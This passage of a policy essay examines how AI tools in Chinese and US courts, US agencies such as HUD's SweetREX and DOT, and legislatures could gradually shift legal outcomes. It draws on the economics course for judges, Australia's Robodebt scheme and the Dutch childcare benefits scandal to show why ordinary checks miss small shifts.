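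In this model, the tool also always leans in the same direction. If a new AI model arrived each year and was equally likely to lean 2 points in either direction, the typical gap after 20 years without correction would be about 0.9 points instead of 4. The starting lean of 2 points may also be too high. In the earlier example of judges who delegate 4% of their cases, the shift was 0.24 points. With a starting lean of that size and 5% correction, the gap would settle at about half a point. The gap can't grow forever in any case, because the tool mainly affects close cases and the number of those is limited.

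Researchers could estimate *r* from citation records and *d* from an experiment that assigns a tool to judges at random. Nobody has measured *c*, the rate at which a legal system corrects an unidentified lean, and nobody knows how much of an earlier AI-driven shift carries over into new decisions. Without those two numbers, the model cannot predict whether a real shift would fade, level off or keep growing.

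### China's attempt to make rulings uniform

China has deliberately created some of the conditions that would let small shifts add up. Its Same Type Case Reference system, introduced in 2015, lets judges upload a complaint or hearing record and find similar past cases. According to Ferrari and colleagues, the software can also suggest an outcome, calculate an expected sentence and draft a judgment. Accountability rules require judges to decide consistently with earlier cases. The purpose is partly to treat like cases alike and partly to supervise ordinary judges and restrict their discretion.

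China's Supreme People's Court introduced FaXin, a national legal AI model, in 2024. Ferrari and colleagues, citing a forthcoming paper by Lim and Akdemir, write that it alerts supervisors whenever a judge's decision differs from its recommendation. The system also records each action for the judge's performance review. Judges therefore have a career reason to agree with the AI even in close cases, and their decisions may help to train the next version. Litigants don't see the data or software behind the judgment.

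Such a system could spread a bias quickly because it discourages the disagreement that would otherwise offset the bias. It might also make correction faster. If the Supreme People's Court noticed that the software's recommended sentences were too long, it could change them for every court at once. The past cases could also introduce bias, because China's public database of more than 160 million court documents is incomplete. If courts were less likely to publish acquittals, for example, the software would learn from a record with too many convictions.

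There is little evidence of what these systems have achieved. Ferrari and colleagues cite research finding that System 206, a separate tool for criminal cases in Shanghai, had uneven benefits and that courts used it mostly in simple, high-volume cases. They don't report any measurement of whether similar cases across China now have more similar outcomes, and they say it is unclear how many decisions involve AI.

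## How could AI change rules, enforcement and legislation?

An AI tool that slightly shifted the wording of a regulation or statute would not need to influence judges, because they would spread the change by applying the text correctly. But this stage also has more protection, because agencies and legislatures publish most of their drafts, and anyone who expects to lose from one has a reason to read it closely.

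US agencies have tested or planned AI tools for nearly every step of rulemaking, from choosing the subject to answering significant public comments. Harvard EELP's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) describes answering those comments as a legal duty. Repealing a rule normally takes the same steps as making one.

### Choosing which rules to delete

SweetREX is the clearest documented case of an agency tool designed to favor a particular outcome. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, introduced it at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in mid-2025. HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), a set of internal documents released under freedom of information law, contains instructions for staff and slides describing the tool as an "AI solution for regulation extermination".

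SweetREX takes each section of a regulation, together with the statutes behind it, and judges whether those statutes require the section. It records the answer in a spreadsheet, and staff then agree or disagree. The instructions tell them that "the proposed regulatory eliminations are the default case". What happens next depends on both answers:

| Does a statute require the section, according to the tool? | Staff response | Explanation staff must write | Next step for policy staff |
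| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | Agree | None | Delete the section and end the review |
| No | Disagree | Three to four sentences | Keep the section, but look for parts to delete |
| Yes | Agree | None | Keep the section, but look for parts to delete |
| Yes | Disagree | About one sentence | Delete the section and end the review |

Any section that staff want to keep goes through a second search for cuts. Staff don't recheck the sections they agree to delete, though lawyers still review them. Three extra sentences are a small burden for one section, but someone with hundreds to review and a deadline might agree to delete the doubtful ones.

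The tool's criteria also favor deregulation, since all nine are reasons to cut a rule, such as "undue burdens on small businesses". One applies when the costs to private parties appear to outweigh the public benefits, but the slide on the model's inputs lists only statutes. The model would have to make that comparison using whatever it had learned in training.

An elected government is entitled to want fewer regulations, and this one announced its aim openly. But people who read a published proposal see only the reasons for deleting a rule, not that an official who wanted to keep it had to write more than one who wanted to delete it.

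It is less clear whether SweetREX changed any rules. In June 2025 Langmack (2025), a HUD official, emailed a colleague the instructions with spreadsheets covering the department's main offices, so the project had gone beyond a sales pitch. The Center for Progressive Reform, which campaigns for stronger regulation, writes in *FAR from the APA* that DOGE used the tool on more than 1,000 sections of HUD rules, and reportedly to write every deregulation at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. But the documents do not show whether HUD wrote or rescinded any rule because of the tool, according to a person familiar with them cited in FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*. HUD did not answer FedScoop's questions, and its public inventory of AI uses does not list the tool. Democracy Forward, the legal group that obtained the documents, says the White House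 budget office has also rolled out a SweetREX "plan builder" for updating regulations.

The completed spreadsheets would be unusually good evidence of whether officials follow the tool's recommendations. Each row records what the tool recommended and whether the official agreed, so a researcher could count how often officials overruled it in each direction. The counts would not show what officials would have decided without the tool.

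An AI tool without such pointed instructions may give answers that an agency's leaders don't want. *EPA's new AI tool disagrees with Zeldin on climate change* (Chemnick, 2025) reported that a new chatbot at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described climate change as dangerous while the agency's head was preparing to argue that greenhouse gases posed no risk to the public. Which way an agency's tool leans therefore depends partly on the underlying model and partly on what officials tell it to look for. The SweetREX slides mention more than 8,000 words of instructions.

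### Drafting rules and estimating their costs

The US Department of Transportation (DOT) planned to use Google's Gemini to write regulations. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that a presenter told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. The department's top lawyer said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that "we want good enough". In a demonstration, Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it lacked the regulatory text.

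A bias would more likely enter through a complete draft than through missing text, which any reader would notice. The draft might, for example, contain a sensible definition that happens to exclude somebody. One employee expected the job to become proofreading, which is good for finding wrong citations but poor for finding alternatives that the draft never mentions. DOT had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers, so fewer people remained who might think of those alternatives.

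The department had already used AI to draft one aviation rule, which was unpublished as of January. In April, *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) still described the wider project as a reported plan. Neither source identifies a Gemini-drafted rule that is in force.

Small choices in cost estimates can also decide whether a rule is adopted. Suppose a proposed rule would make 20,000 small workplaces keep a safety log and would prevent injuries worth $8 million a year. At $50 an hour, the rule would cost $6 million a year if each log took six hours, which is less than the benefit, but $10 million if it took ten. Both estimates could be reasonable, but an AI tool that regularly produced the higher one would lead agencies to adopt fewer rules. Employers and unions can challenge an estimate once an agency publishes it, but they don't get that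 chance if the agency drops the rule before proposing it.

SweetREX could also affect the public's opportunity to object. According to the HUD documents, it writes two versions of each deletion at once, an ordinary proposal and a "direct final rule". A direct final rule takes effect without a second publication unless people send significant objections. The instructions reserve it for routine changes, but once both versions are written, choosing the faster one takes almost no extra work.

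### Summarising public comments

Agencies have used software to sort comments for years. The law professor Cary Coglianese recalled in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by hand. Language models can do this much faster and can also classify comments by meaning. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses one to classify each commenter as supporting a proposal, opposing it or neutral, according to Lee's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). DOT uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment.

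These labels can hide the most useful part of a comment. Someone might write, "I support this rule, but the 50-employee threshold leaves out most farms." A tool that labels this "support" is correct, but an official who reads only the totals will miss the objection. One well-supported objection can matter more legally than 10,000 identical letters, but a summary that ranked arguments by how often they appeared would favour organised campaigns over a single engineer who had found a flaw.

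SweetREX would group the comments by argument and let staff select the arguments they believe belong in the final rule. It would then email them a draft within minutes. If it merged a strong objection into a weaker one, the draft might answer only the weaker one.

Jonathan Walter, a civil rights lawyer, told Government Executive that officials could instruct a tool to ignore any comment mentioning race or gender. He based this fear on a 2025 case in which DOGE staff asked ChatGPT to judge in under 120 characters whether humanities grants involved diversity programmes. He gave no example of an agency filtering comments this way.

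Courts provide a check here, because they can strike down a rule if the agency failed to answer a significant comment. This gives more protection to people who can afford to sue. Comments are also mostly public, so outsiders can run their own analysis and compare it with the agency's, which they could not do with a private memo to a judge.

But commenters may not know they need to check. In October 2025, Student Defense, a legal group for students, sued the US Department of Education over its alleged use of AI to review and answer comments (Student Defense, 2025). EPA has said only that it may use AI for this in "certain rulemakings", according to *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal* (Chemnick, 2025).

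Agencies face a similar difficulty, as checking an AI summary of thousands of comments may take as much work as summarising them by hand, according to *Some First Principles*. The paper suggests running the tool on old rulemakings and comparing the results with the agency's own analysis. An ordinary chatbot could do poorly on this test. Researchers at PNNL, a US national laboratory, found that a chatbot given simple prompts sorted comments inconsistently, so they divided the work into smaller steps.

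The UK government has tested its tool, Consult, in a similar way. Consult suggests themes for the written answers to a public consultation and sorts the answers by theme. In 2025 its developers compared it with human reviewers on a Scottish Government consultation about cosmetic procedures. Such tests measure how often a tool's choices match people's, but a tool with a high score could still be biased. For example, the few answers it misplaced might come mostly from patients who did not use medical terms.

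### Complaints and inspections that nobody selects

A rule has little effect on people whose complaints nobody investigates. Agencies usually receive more complaints than they can handle, so they have to choose which ones to pursue. An AI tool that triages complaints can therefore change who benefits from a law even if the law's text stays the same.

Suppose a housing agency receives 10,000 complaints a year and can inspect 2,000 homes. Half of the complaints are long and detailed and half are short, but 40% of each kind involve a real violation. If the agency chose at random, it would inspect about 1,000 homes from each group. A tool that ranked detailed complaints higher might select 1,400 homes with detailed complaints and 600 with short ones.

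| | Random choice | Choice by the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspections after detailed complaints | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Inspections after short complaints | 1,000 | 600 |
| Violations found after detailed complaints | 400 | 560 |
| Violations found after short complaints | 400 | 240 |
| All violations found | 800 | 800 |

Inspectors would find as many violations as before, so the agency's main performance figure would not change. Yet 160 fewer households with short complaints would get help. These households would not receive refusal letters, and their files would contain no reasons for a court to examine. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that courts should generally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

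People have more to challenge when a tool wrongly selects them than when it delays their case. Victims of Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, received demands for money. A benefit claimant whom a tool puts in a slow queue may receive nothing for months, and a delay is usually harder to appeal than a denial.

The tool's rankings can also distort the data used to train its next version. If inspectors rarely visit one neighbourhood, the agency will record few violations there. A new model trained on those records may then rank complaints from that neighbourhood even lower. Inspecting some randomly chosen cases each year would limit this problem and reveal violations the tool missed.

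Agencies already use AI in enforcement. EPA (2025) describes a trial model that helps to target inspections. The agency also uses AI to review leases for violations of lead disclosure rules and intends to have it draft enforcement actions, according to Mondaq's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence*. EPA says government still makes the final decision. That helps anyone facing an enforcement action, but it doesn't help a tenant if the tool fails to flag the landlord's violation.

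Other tools check for conflicts with political priorities. Willson (2025) reported in *EPA taps AI to assess whether earmarked projects meet Trump priorities* that EPA staff used an AI prompt to flag phrases such as "climate crisis" in proposals for water projects that Congress had already approved. An applicant with a well-informed consultant could delete the phrase without changing the project, while a small town might not know to do so.

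In September 2026 HUD was preparing to use an AI tool to analyse every check written by its grant recipients, according to FedScoop's *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns* (2026). Checking every recipient avoids leaving some unexamined, but advocates worried about the effect on small ones. Even if the tool flagged large and small organisations equally often, those without accountants would find it harder to respond to a flag.

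These reports show that agencies let AI influence whom they examine. None includes figures on who gained or lost after agencies began using the tools, so a lasting change in enforcement is plausible but unproven.

### The US federal inventory

The White House budget office's latest public list contains 3,611 AI uses across the federal government, not counting the Pentagon and intelligence agencies. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the increase from the year before at 105%, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts it at nearly 70%, apparently because they start from different totals for 2024. Much of the increase came from better reporting. NASA, for example, went from 18 entries to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects.

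Most of the listed uses were still in planning or trials, and about 9% had already ended. The list also doesn't show how many decisions each tool affects. One entry could be a chatbot that summarises a few emails or a system that sorts a million claims. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also lets agencies report some common uses once for many offices. *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) notes that most descriptions are about a sentence long.

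Agencies labelled 445 uses "high-impact", which brings extra safeguards. They decided that another 110 did not qualify, even though uses of that kind normally would. Valerie Wirtschafter, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop that many agencies justified this by saying AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. A triage tool or an AI-written first draft could easily fall outside that definition, because a person still decides. Such uses are the most likely to shift legal outcomes gradually, and the inventory may contain the least information about them.

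### How the details of a draft survive into law

Legislators usually argue about the main purpose of a bill and a few contested clauses. The rest tends to stay as the first drafter wrote it, because changing a clause requires somebody to notice it, propose an amendment and find enough votes. Many of these details have more than one reasonable wording:

| Part of the bill | One possible wording | An alternative | Who is affected by the choice |
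| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Definition | A worker is anyone with an employment contract | A worker is anyone paid for personal labour | Delivery drivers and other contractors |
| Exemption | Landlords with fewer than five homes are exempt | Landlords with fewer than ten are exempt | Tenants whose landlord has five to nine homes |
| Deadline | If the agency misses the deadline, the application succeeds | If the agency misses the deadline, the application fails | Applicants at an understaffed agency |
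| Delegation | The minister must set a safety standard | The minister may set a safety standard | People the standard would protect |

The cutoff in an exemption can greatly change how many homes a law covers. In a hypothetical state with 400,000 rented homes, a bill would make landlords repair broken heating within a week. The legislature wants to spare small landlords, so a staff member asks an AI tool for a standard exemption. Exempting landlords with fewer than five homes would leave out 120,000 rented homes, while exempting those with fewer than ten would leave out 180,000.

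If the tool writes "fewer than five", the law covers 280,000 homes. If it writes "fewer than ten", the law covers 220,000, and 60,000 households lose the right to a quick repair. No reader would call either number an error, and both drafts would match the summary "protects tenants while exempting small landlords". If a tenant in one of those 60,000 homes later sued, the judge would be right to rule against them.

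A language model might produce ten only because that number was common in the statutes in its training data. Other states may have chosen it after a compromise or because their housing markets were different. The number changes the rights of 60,000 households, compared with the 1,800 cases a year in which a tool changed the result in the earlier court example, although only households whose heating fails would be worse off in practice.

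AI checks for consistency could have a similar effect. Security researcher Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in Schneier on Security's *AI Will Write Complex Laws* that AI could detect when an insurance bill repeatedly lists several types of disaster but omits one in a single place. Catching such omissions would often be valuable. In 2015, more than seven million Americans nearly lost help with their health insurance because of a four-word mistake in the Affordable Care Act. But an omission might also be a deliberate compromise, perhaps to exclude flood damage from one expensive benefit. A drafter who mistook it for a typo and accepted the tool's correction would undo that compromise.

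### Lobbyists, copied bills and overworked legislators

Legislators relied on other people's drafts long before AI. Schneier and Sanders cite a study that searched US state bills for text borrowed from other states or from model bills written by lobbyists. The legislatures with the fewest resources borrowed the most. A part-time legislator with little staff needs help, and lobbyists offer research and drafting for free.

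Schneier and Sanders argue that AI could reduce this dependence. A drafting tool might help a small office as much as several extra employees, at far lower cost. Legislators could also use it to check what a lobbyist's paragraph would do before adding that paragraph to a bill. The US House already uses AI to help show how bills relate to existing law, and Ohio has used an AI tool since 2020 to revise its administrative law.

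The same tools can help lobbyists. Schneier on Security's *How AI Could Write Our Laws* describes "microlegislation", small provisions that benefit a narrow interest, sometimes without other readers noticing. The political scientist Amy McKay, who coined the term, studied 564 amendments to the Affordable Care Act that a Senate committee considered in 2009, along with the positions of 866 lobbying groups. She found that some lobbyists' comments became amendments almost directly, and that contributions to senators on the committee increased the amendments' chances of passing.

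An AI system for this kind of lobbying would need to propose many small changes to a bill, predict whether readers would see them as important, and estimate how much money each would make for the client. It would then need to work out which legislators to approach. The essay presented such a system as possible but hypothetical. AI models have improved greatly since, so drafting is unlikely to be the main obstacle now. Lobbyists would still need access and money, which suggests that AI would help well-connected groups more than new ones.

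People can already use an attractive bill to hide a narrow interest. A 2013 Massachusetts bill proposed limiting the commercial use of schoolchildren's data. Many privacy advocates liked it, but Microsoft's lobbyists were behind it and wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms. AI would make it easier to look for similar opportunities in many states at once.

It is hard to predict which effect will be stronger. A legislator who uses a chatbot's draft instead of a lobbyist's avoids one known interest's influence but accepts the chatbot's defaults, which perhaps nobody has examined. Lobbyists on opposite sides also tend to expose each other's tricks, while legislators in many states could receive similar wording from the same model without anyone opposing it. Researchers have been able to trace copied bills because the same passages appeared in different places, but they would find it harder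 to trace an idea that a model had reworded each time.

AI could also change who makes decisions. Schneier and Sanders expect it to help legislators write longer, more detailed statutes, which would leave agencies less discretion. They cite research on US federal laws from 1993 to 2014 which found that major laws were 65% more complex under divided government, probably because legislators did not trust a president from the other party to fill in the details. More detail would in principle give elected legislators more control, but they would also have more to read and might rely on AI summaries of bills that AI had helped to write.

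### AI in parliaments today

In 2023, members of a Brazilian city council passed a law and learned only afterwards that a colleague had written it with ChatGPT. Schneier and Sanders doubt that disclosure would have changed the vote. It would still have let researchers know which laws to examine later.

In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a new office to oversee the use of AI in writing and revising laws, and said it expected this to speed up lawmaking by 70%. The planned system would link laws with court rulings and data on public services, and suggest amendments. If it learned from rulings that another AI tool had influenced, its amendments could turn a slant in those rulings into permanent law. But the same records could also help officials notice that outcomes had changed, if someone checked them for this.

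Official advice for parliaments is more cautious. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, published guidelines in December 2024 that stress human oversight but do not bind its members. But a person who approves a finished draft can check whether the exemption for small landlords makes sense and still may never ask why the threshold is ten. Parliaments could make such choices easier to see by requiring AI-assisted drafts to come with a short list of every threshold, exemption and deadline, with at least one alternative for each and an estimate of how many people the alternative would affect.

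## Why have past shifts in legal outcomes gone unnoticed?

Nobody has yet measured an AI tool shifting the outcomes of real cases, but economists have measured such a shift from a two-week economics course. Almost half of US federal judges took the course between 1976 and 1999. Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, found that judges who had attended ruled against government regulators more often and sent more defendants to prison. Their study appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* fifty years after the course began.

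### A two-week course in economics

Henry Manne, who started the course, was a leading figure in law and economics, a movement that assesses legal rules by their costs and benefits. Much of the course's funding came from businesses and conservative foundations, and the judges stayed for free at a beachside hotel. Judges appointed by both parties praised the course. Paul Michel, an appeals judge, wrote that it "helped to provide a principled basis for deciding close cases".

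Judges chose whether to attend the course, and those who did already differed from those who never went. Ash and colleagues therefore compared attendees only with each other. Suppose one judge attended in 1979 and a colleague on the same court in 1984. If the course had an effect, the first judge's rulings should have changed after 1979 relative to the colleague's. Courts mostly assign cases at random, so the two would have had similar cases, and any national change in law or politics would have affected both. The year a judge attended also depended partly on luck, because for about a decade the course had more applicants than places and the organisers admitted judges in the order they applied.

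The economists applied this method to about 200,000 appeal decisions and a million criminal sentences:

| What they measured | Change after the course |
| --- | --- |
| Economic reasoning in appeal opinions | Up by about 0.3 standard deviations |
| Appeals judges' votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up by 16 to 17 percentage points |
| Convicted defendants sent to prison by trial judges | Up by about 6 percentage points |
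| Length of prison sentences | Up by about 20%, though this depends more on the method |
| Conservative votes in appeals unrelated to economics | No clear change |

The last row counts against the idea that attendees were becoming more conservative about everything. Sentences for drug crimes also rose less than sentences for other crimes, perhaps because Milton Friedman, who wanted to legalise drugs, lectured on the course.

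The estimates are less certain than they look in the table. Some attendees may already have been turning against regulators in the three years before they took the course, although this trend disappears in several versions of the analysis. The result on regulators disappears if the analysis gives equal weight to every case, rather than to every judge in each year. Because everyone in the comparison eventually took the course, the method can measure only its short-run effects.

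Ash and colleagues cautiously assumed that attending raised a judge's share of conservative votes in economic cases by 5 percentage points. About 40% of the judges had attended, so the appeals courts as a whole would have moved by roughly 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, or 2 points. That is a tenth of the total rise in conservative voting from the mid-1970s to the early 2000s. It is also close to the 1.8-point shift in the imaginary landlord courts, so a shift of that size is plausible.

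The Washington Post reported in 1980 that big corporations were paying for the course, but its critics could not point to a wrong decision. In 1993, for example, Judge E. Grady Jolly, who had attended the course, rejected a plan by the Environmental Protection Agency to make local producers pay for a new water supply after groundwater contamination. He called the plan "arbitrary and capricious", a standard legal ground for overturning an agency's decision, and courts have since cited the ruling more than 200 times. Jolly also wrote that the course had given him "a sound theoretical and rational structure for my decisions", but nobody can know whether he would have ruled differently without it.

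Cases like Jolly's usually have good lawyers on both sides, so the study weakens the argument that opposing lawyers would cancel out a tool's bias. Although lawyers can point out a precedent the judge has missed, they cannot easily undo a change in how much weight the judge gives to a precedent.

Like the economics course for judges, an AI research tool could influence judges in many courts in the same direction, mostly in close cases, without making any of them feel less independent. Its effect might be weaker, because the course was designed to change how judges think and a list of search results is not. But judges knew they were listening to economists and could argue with them, and the course ended after two weeks. They may use a research tool every day without knowing that it favors one direction.

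An AI-driven shift would probably also be harder to measure than the effect of the course. The course organisers kept lists of who had attended and when, and judges went in different years. But a court may give all its judges a new AI tool on the same day, the vendor may replace the underlying model a few months later, and few judges record which cases they used the tool for.

### Robodebt in Australia

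Two welfare scandals, neither involving a language model, show how slowly ordinary checks can work even when the harm is large. Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on a simple calculation, explained in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024). People on benefits who had casual or part-time work reported their income every fortnight. The scheme took their annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with what they had reported.

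Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months, then lost the job and lived on benefits for the next six. Spread over the year's 26 fortnights, the income comes to A$1,000 a fortnight, so the student would seem to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. Unless the student could prove otherwise, the department demanded money back, usually without an official looking at the file. The law required the department to use the income people actually received in each fortnight, except in very rare cases.

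The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) and Kyrou's speech together give the main dates:

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| December 2014 | Government lawyers advise that averaging income conflicts with the law |
| March 2015 | A cabinet committee approves the scheme, based on a proposal that mentions neither averaging nor the legal problem |
| Late 2016 | The scheme attracts heavy public criticism after its online system opens |
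| March 2017 | Terry Carney, a tribunal member, rules that averaging cannot prove a debt |
| April 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, finds the scheme lawful, and it resumes after a pause |
| September 2019 | The government's Solicitor-General advises that parts of the method are unlawful |
| November 2019 | The government stops raising debts from averaged income alone |

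Carney's ruling came 32 months before the government stopped using averaging. Between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal questioned averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in only about 114, so the department lost this argument roughly four times out of five. But the tribunal heard these cases in private and did not publish the decisions. The department accepted each loss and carried on as before. It never appealed, although an appeal would probably have produced a public ruling. In May 2018 an internal recommendation warned that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The official who ran the department's internal reviews later admitted she had never read one of the key rulings, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

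The Ombudsman's investigation, by contrast, failed because a senior official intentionally misled it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission made that finding in 2026, nine years after the event. By then the government had settled a class action, agreeing to repay A$751 million and pay another A$112 million, according to The Conversation's *Timeline of the Robodebt scandal*.

Kyrou, a judge, expects new rules for the tribunal's successor to prevent a repeat. The successor must publish decisions with significant legal conclusions, and its president must tell ministers about systemic problems. These rules should help when tribunal members keep raising the same objection, but they would help less with a gradual shift, because members might see nothing to object to. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended considering a public body to audit automated decisions for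 fairness and bias. Such audits would not depend on anyone objecting first.

### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is closer to a gradual shift, because the courts contributed to it one ruling at a time. Parents received an allowance towards childcare and paid part of the cost themselves. If they had missed part of that payment, or a signature, the tax office could reclaim the allowance for the whole year. A family that had received €10,000 and still owed its childminder €500 might have to repay all €10,000. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, found that the law did not explicitly require this "all or nothing" approach.

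| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 2005 | A new benefits law takes effect without the exception for extreme cases that official advisers had recommended |
| 2009 | The government's lawyer favours judging each case on its merits but calls full repayment "arguable", and the tax office chooses full repayment |
| 2011–2012 | The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upholds full repayment |
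| 2013 | After a much-publicised fraud, the tax office steps up its checks, while officials in another ministry call full repayment a very severe penalty |
| Late 2014 | Tax officials propose reclaiming only the unpaid part, but the other ministry does not want to change the law |
| August 2017 | The National Ombudsman criticises the treatment of 232 families, and ministers regard it as an isolated case |
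| October 2019 | The Council of State reverses its position and allows partial repayment |

Software played a smaller part than in Robodebt, because people chose and applied the all-or-nothing rule. A model trained on earlier applications did select new ones for staff to check by hand. At least between 2016 and 2018, it took applicants' nationality into account, which the Dutch privacy regulator later found discriminatory.

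The inquiry asked a law professor, Zijlstra, to trace how the court's position had developed. One key ruling, from June 2016, relied on a 2011 ruling about housing benefit and on a ruling from earlier in 2016, which itself relied on a different 2011 ruling. Zijlstra could not tell from these references which ruling had settled which point. At least 46 later rulings cited the June 2016 ruling. Each judgment relied on a precedent, but it was hard to find the judgment in which the court had weighed the alternatives.

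In 2017, an accurate AI research tool would have told a judge that settled case law required full repayment. That answer, though correct, would have made the court slightly less likely to change course. The court has since concluded that it cared too much about consistency. In the Raad van State's *Rapport werkgroep rechterlijke oordeelsvorming*, the court's working group recommended less emphasis on uniform rulings and more on the individual.

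People inside government knew for years that parents were suffering, but only from separate cases. Officials who targeted whole groups of parents assumed that 80% were in the wrong, and the inquiry found no figures to support this. The tax office had also refused about two-thirds of requests for personal repayment plans because it suspected malice or gross negligence. The responsible minister learned this figure only in the autumn of 2019, though it might have alarmed someone much earlier.

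The Dutch government resigned over the inquiry's report. Redress has been slow and expensive, with a budget of €11.7 billion, about €3.3 billion of it for running the process (Engwirda, 2025). NL Times (2026) reported in June, citing unnamed sources, that 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation as victims.

Both scandals involved large demands for money, often with no proper legal basis, and the people who received them knew that something had happened to them. Ordinary checks should catch errors like these more easily than a small lean in close cases, yet they still took years. But some of the delay in Australia came from officials hiding what they knew, and officials can't hide a lean that nobody knows about. The examples are also a biased sample, since a shift that nobody noticed cannot appear in a list of scandals.

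### Why the usual checks miss small changes

Few cases reach a higher court. US federal trial courts handle about 330,000 cases a year, the appeals courts about 67,000 and the Supreme Court about 100, according to Ash and colleagues' study. About 98% of appeals court rulings are final. The cases that go further are not a random sample, because the losing side needs money, stamina and a plausible legal mistake to challenge. In the Dutch childcare cases, parents withdrew 21.2% of their court appeals before the hearing, a figure that shocked Schuurmans (2021), a law professor and part-time judge.

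In the hypothetical landlord-tenant courts, 1,800 more tenants lost each year. If 2% of them appealed, the state's appeals judges would see 36 extra cases among all their others. The judges would probably uphold most of those rulings because the cases were close.

A low appeal rate is also weak evidence that judges are deciding cases correctly. Ash and colleagues cite research by Baye and Wright, which found that parties appealed fewer antitrust decisions by judges who had taken economics training. The training may have helped the judges decide these cases correctly, write opinions that were harder to attack, or both. The appeal rate alone cannot distinguish between these effects.

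Requiring a person to approve each decision has a similar weakness. The person sees one file at a time, but a tendency to favor one outcome shows up only across many. Even someone who handles hundreds of related cases can miss a pattern. Aleid Wolfsen, who chaired the Dutch privacy regulator, said the Council of State had apparently never noticed how often dual nationality came up in its childcare cases, according to Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court apologises to childcare benefit scandal victims* (2021).

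A reviewer may also accept a conclusion before opening the file. When a Dutch anti-fraud team suspected a childcare organisation, the tax office could check all the parents who used it. The team's weekly reports show that case workers thought these parents were unlikely to be acting in good faith. Their checks therefore did little to protect parents who had done nothing wrong. When the tax office refused a repayment plan, it often did so without involving a second official.

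Written reasons don't always make a bad decision easier to spot, because a judge may choose the result first and look for the law afterwards. Richard Posner, a long-serving federal appeals judge, was unusually frank about doing this. He told the New York Times in 2017 that he first asked what a sensible resolution would be, then checked whether a precedent or another legal obstacle stood in the way. If an AI summary had made one result look more sensible to a judge who worked this way, the judge's written reasons would be genuine and legally sound, but they would not mention the summary.

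Opinions can still contain traces of an outside influence. Ash and colleagues detected the economics course's influence in the wording of appeal opinions, but they needed software to compare a great many of them. They first listed eleven typical words and phrases, such as "transaction costs", but these were too rare in the opinions for a simple count to be useful. Someone reading a single opinion would have had little chance of noticing the course's influence.

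Judges keep their drafts, discussions and internal memos confidential because they need to be able to test ideas and change their minds. If they treat AI memos the same way, the parties cannot find out what a memo omitted. Researchers who suspect a shift in outcomes ten years later may find that nobody kept the memos.

The AI errors that people have caught were much easier to prove than a gradual shift in outcomes would be. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, describes rulings that federal judges in New Jersey and Mississippi had to withdraw after litigants pointed out made-up quotations, misstated case outcomes and allegations that nobody had made. The litigants had a reason to read the rulings closely and could check them against the court file and the cited cases.

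A litigant would have to repeat the research to discover that a judge's tool had missed a helpful precedent. Counting fabricated quotations is therefore almost no help in detecting whether a tool favors certain outcomes. Fabrications should become rarer as the tools improve, and judges may then check AI work less carefully even if the tools favor those outcomes as strongly as before.

### What evaluations of court AI leave out

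Courts and governments evaluate some of their AI tools, but usually not for their effect on legal outcomes. In a review for the Nuffield Foundation, Sargeant mapped 45 tools in use or development in the UK's administrative, civil and family justice systems, and found public evaluations for only a small minority. No study examined what happened to people whose cases were triaged, advised on or decided with the help of AI in a UK justice setting.

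Sargeant calls this the measurement gap. Evaluators mostly ask staff how much time a tool saved and whether they were satisfied with its output. A tool that saved every judge an hour a day and changed the winner in 2% of cases would do well on both questions. Better data would solve only part of the problem. Many people with legal problems never reach a court, so they don't appear in its records. Even for cases in the records, it can be hard to tell bias against a group from sound legal reasoning.

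The tools that researchers study also differ from the ones that people use. British institutions mostly use general-purpose commercial models, whose training data and internal workings outsiders cannot inspect. Sargeant cites evidence that specialised legal models are more reliable on UK legal tasks, and suggests that commercial availability has influenced institutions' choice of model more than evidence has. A reassuring study of one model may therefore reveal little about the one a judge uses.

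The legitimacy gap concerns how people experience the process. Evaluations measure a tool's performance, but the people in a case also care whether someone listened to them and made an independent judgment. Some research suggests that even limited AI assistance in a tribunal can make the process seem less fair. Official policy addresses this concern mainly through human oversight. Sargeant found no evaluation of a tool in use in the UK that tested whether this oversight works or whether staff can sustain it.

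Finally, Sargeant describes a transparency gap. Many evaluations are internal or incomplete, and vendors and departments that assess their own tools have reasons to be optimistic. Independent evaluation is less established in the justice system than in other public services. This gap and the measurement gap matter most for detecting a gradual shift, because an outsider would need both a record of who won and permission to use it.

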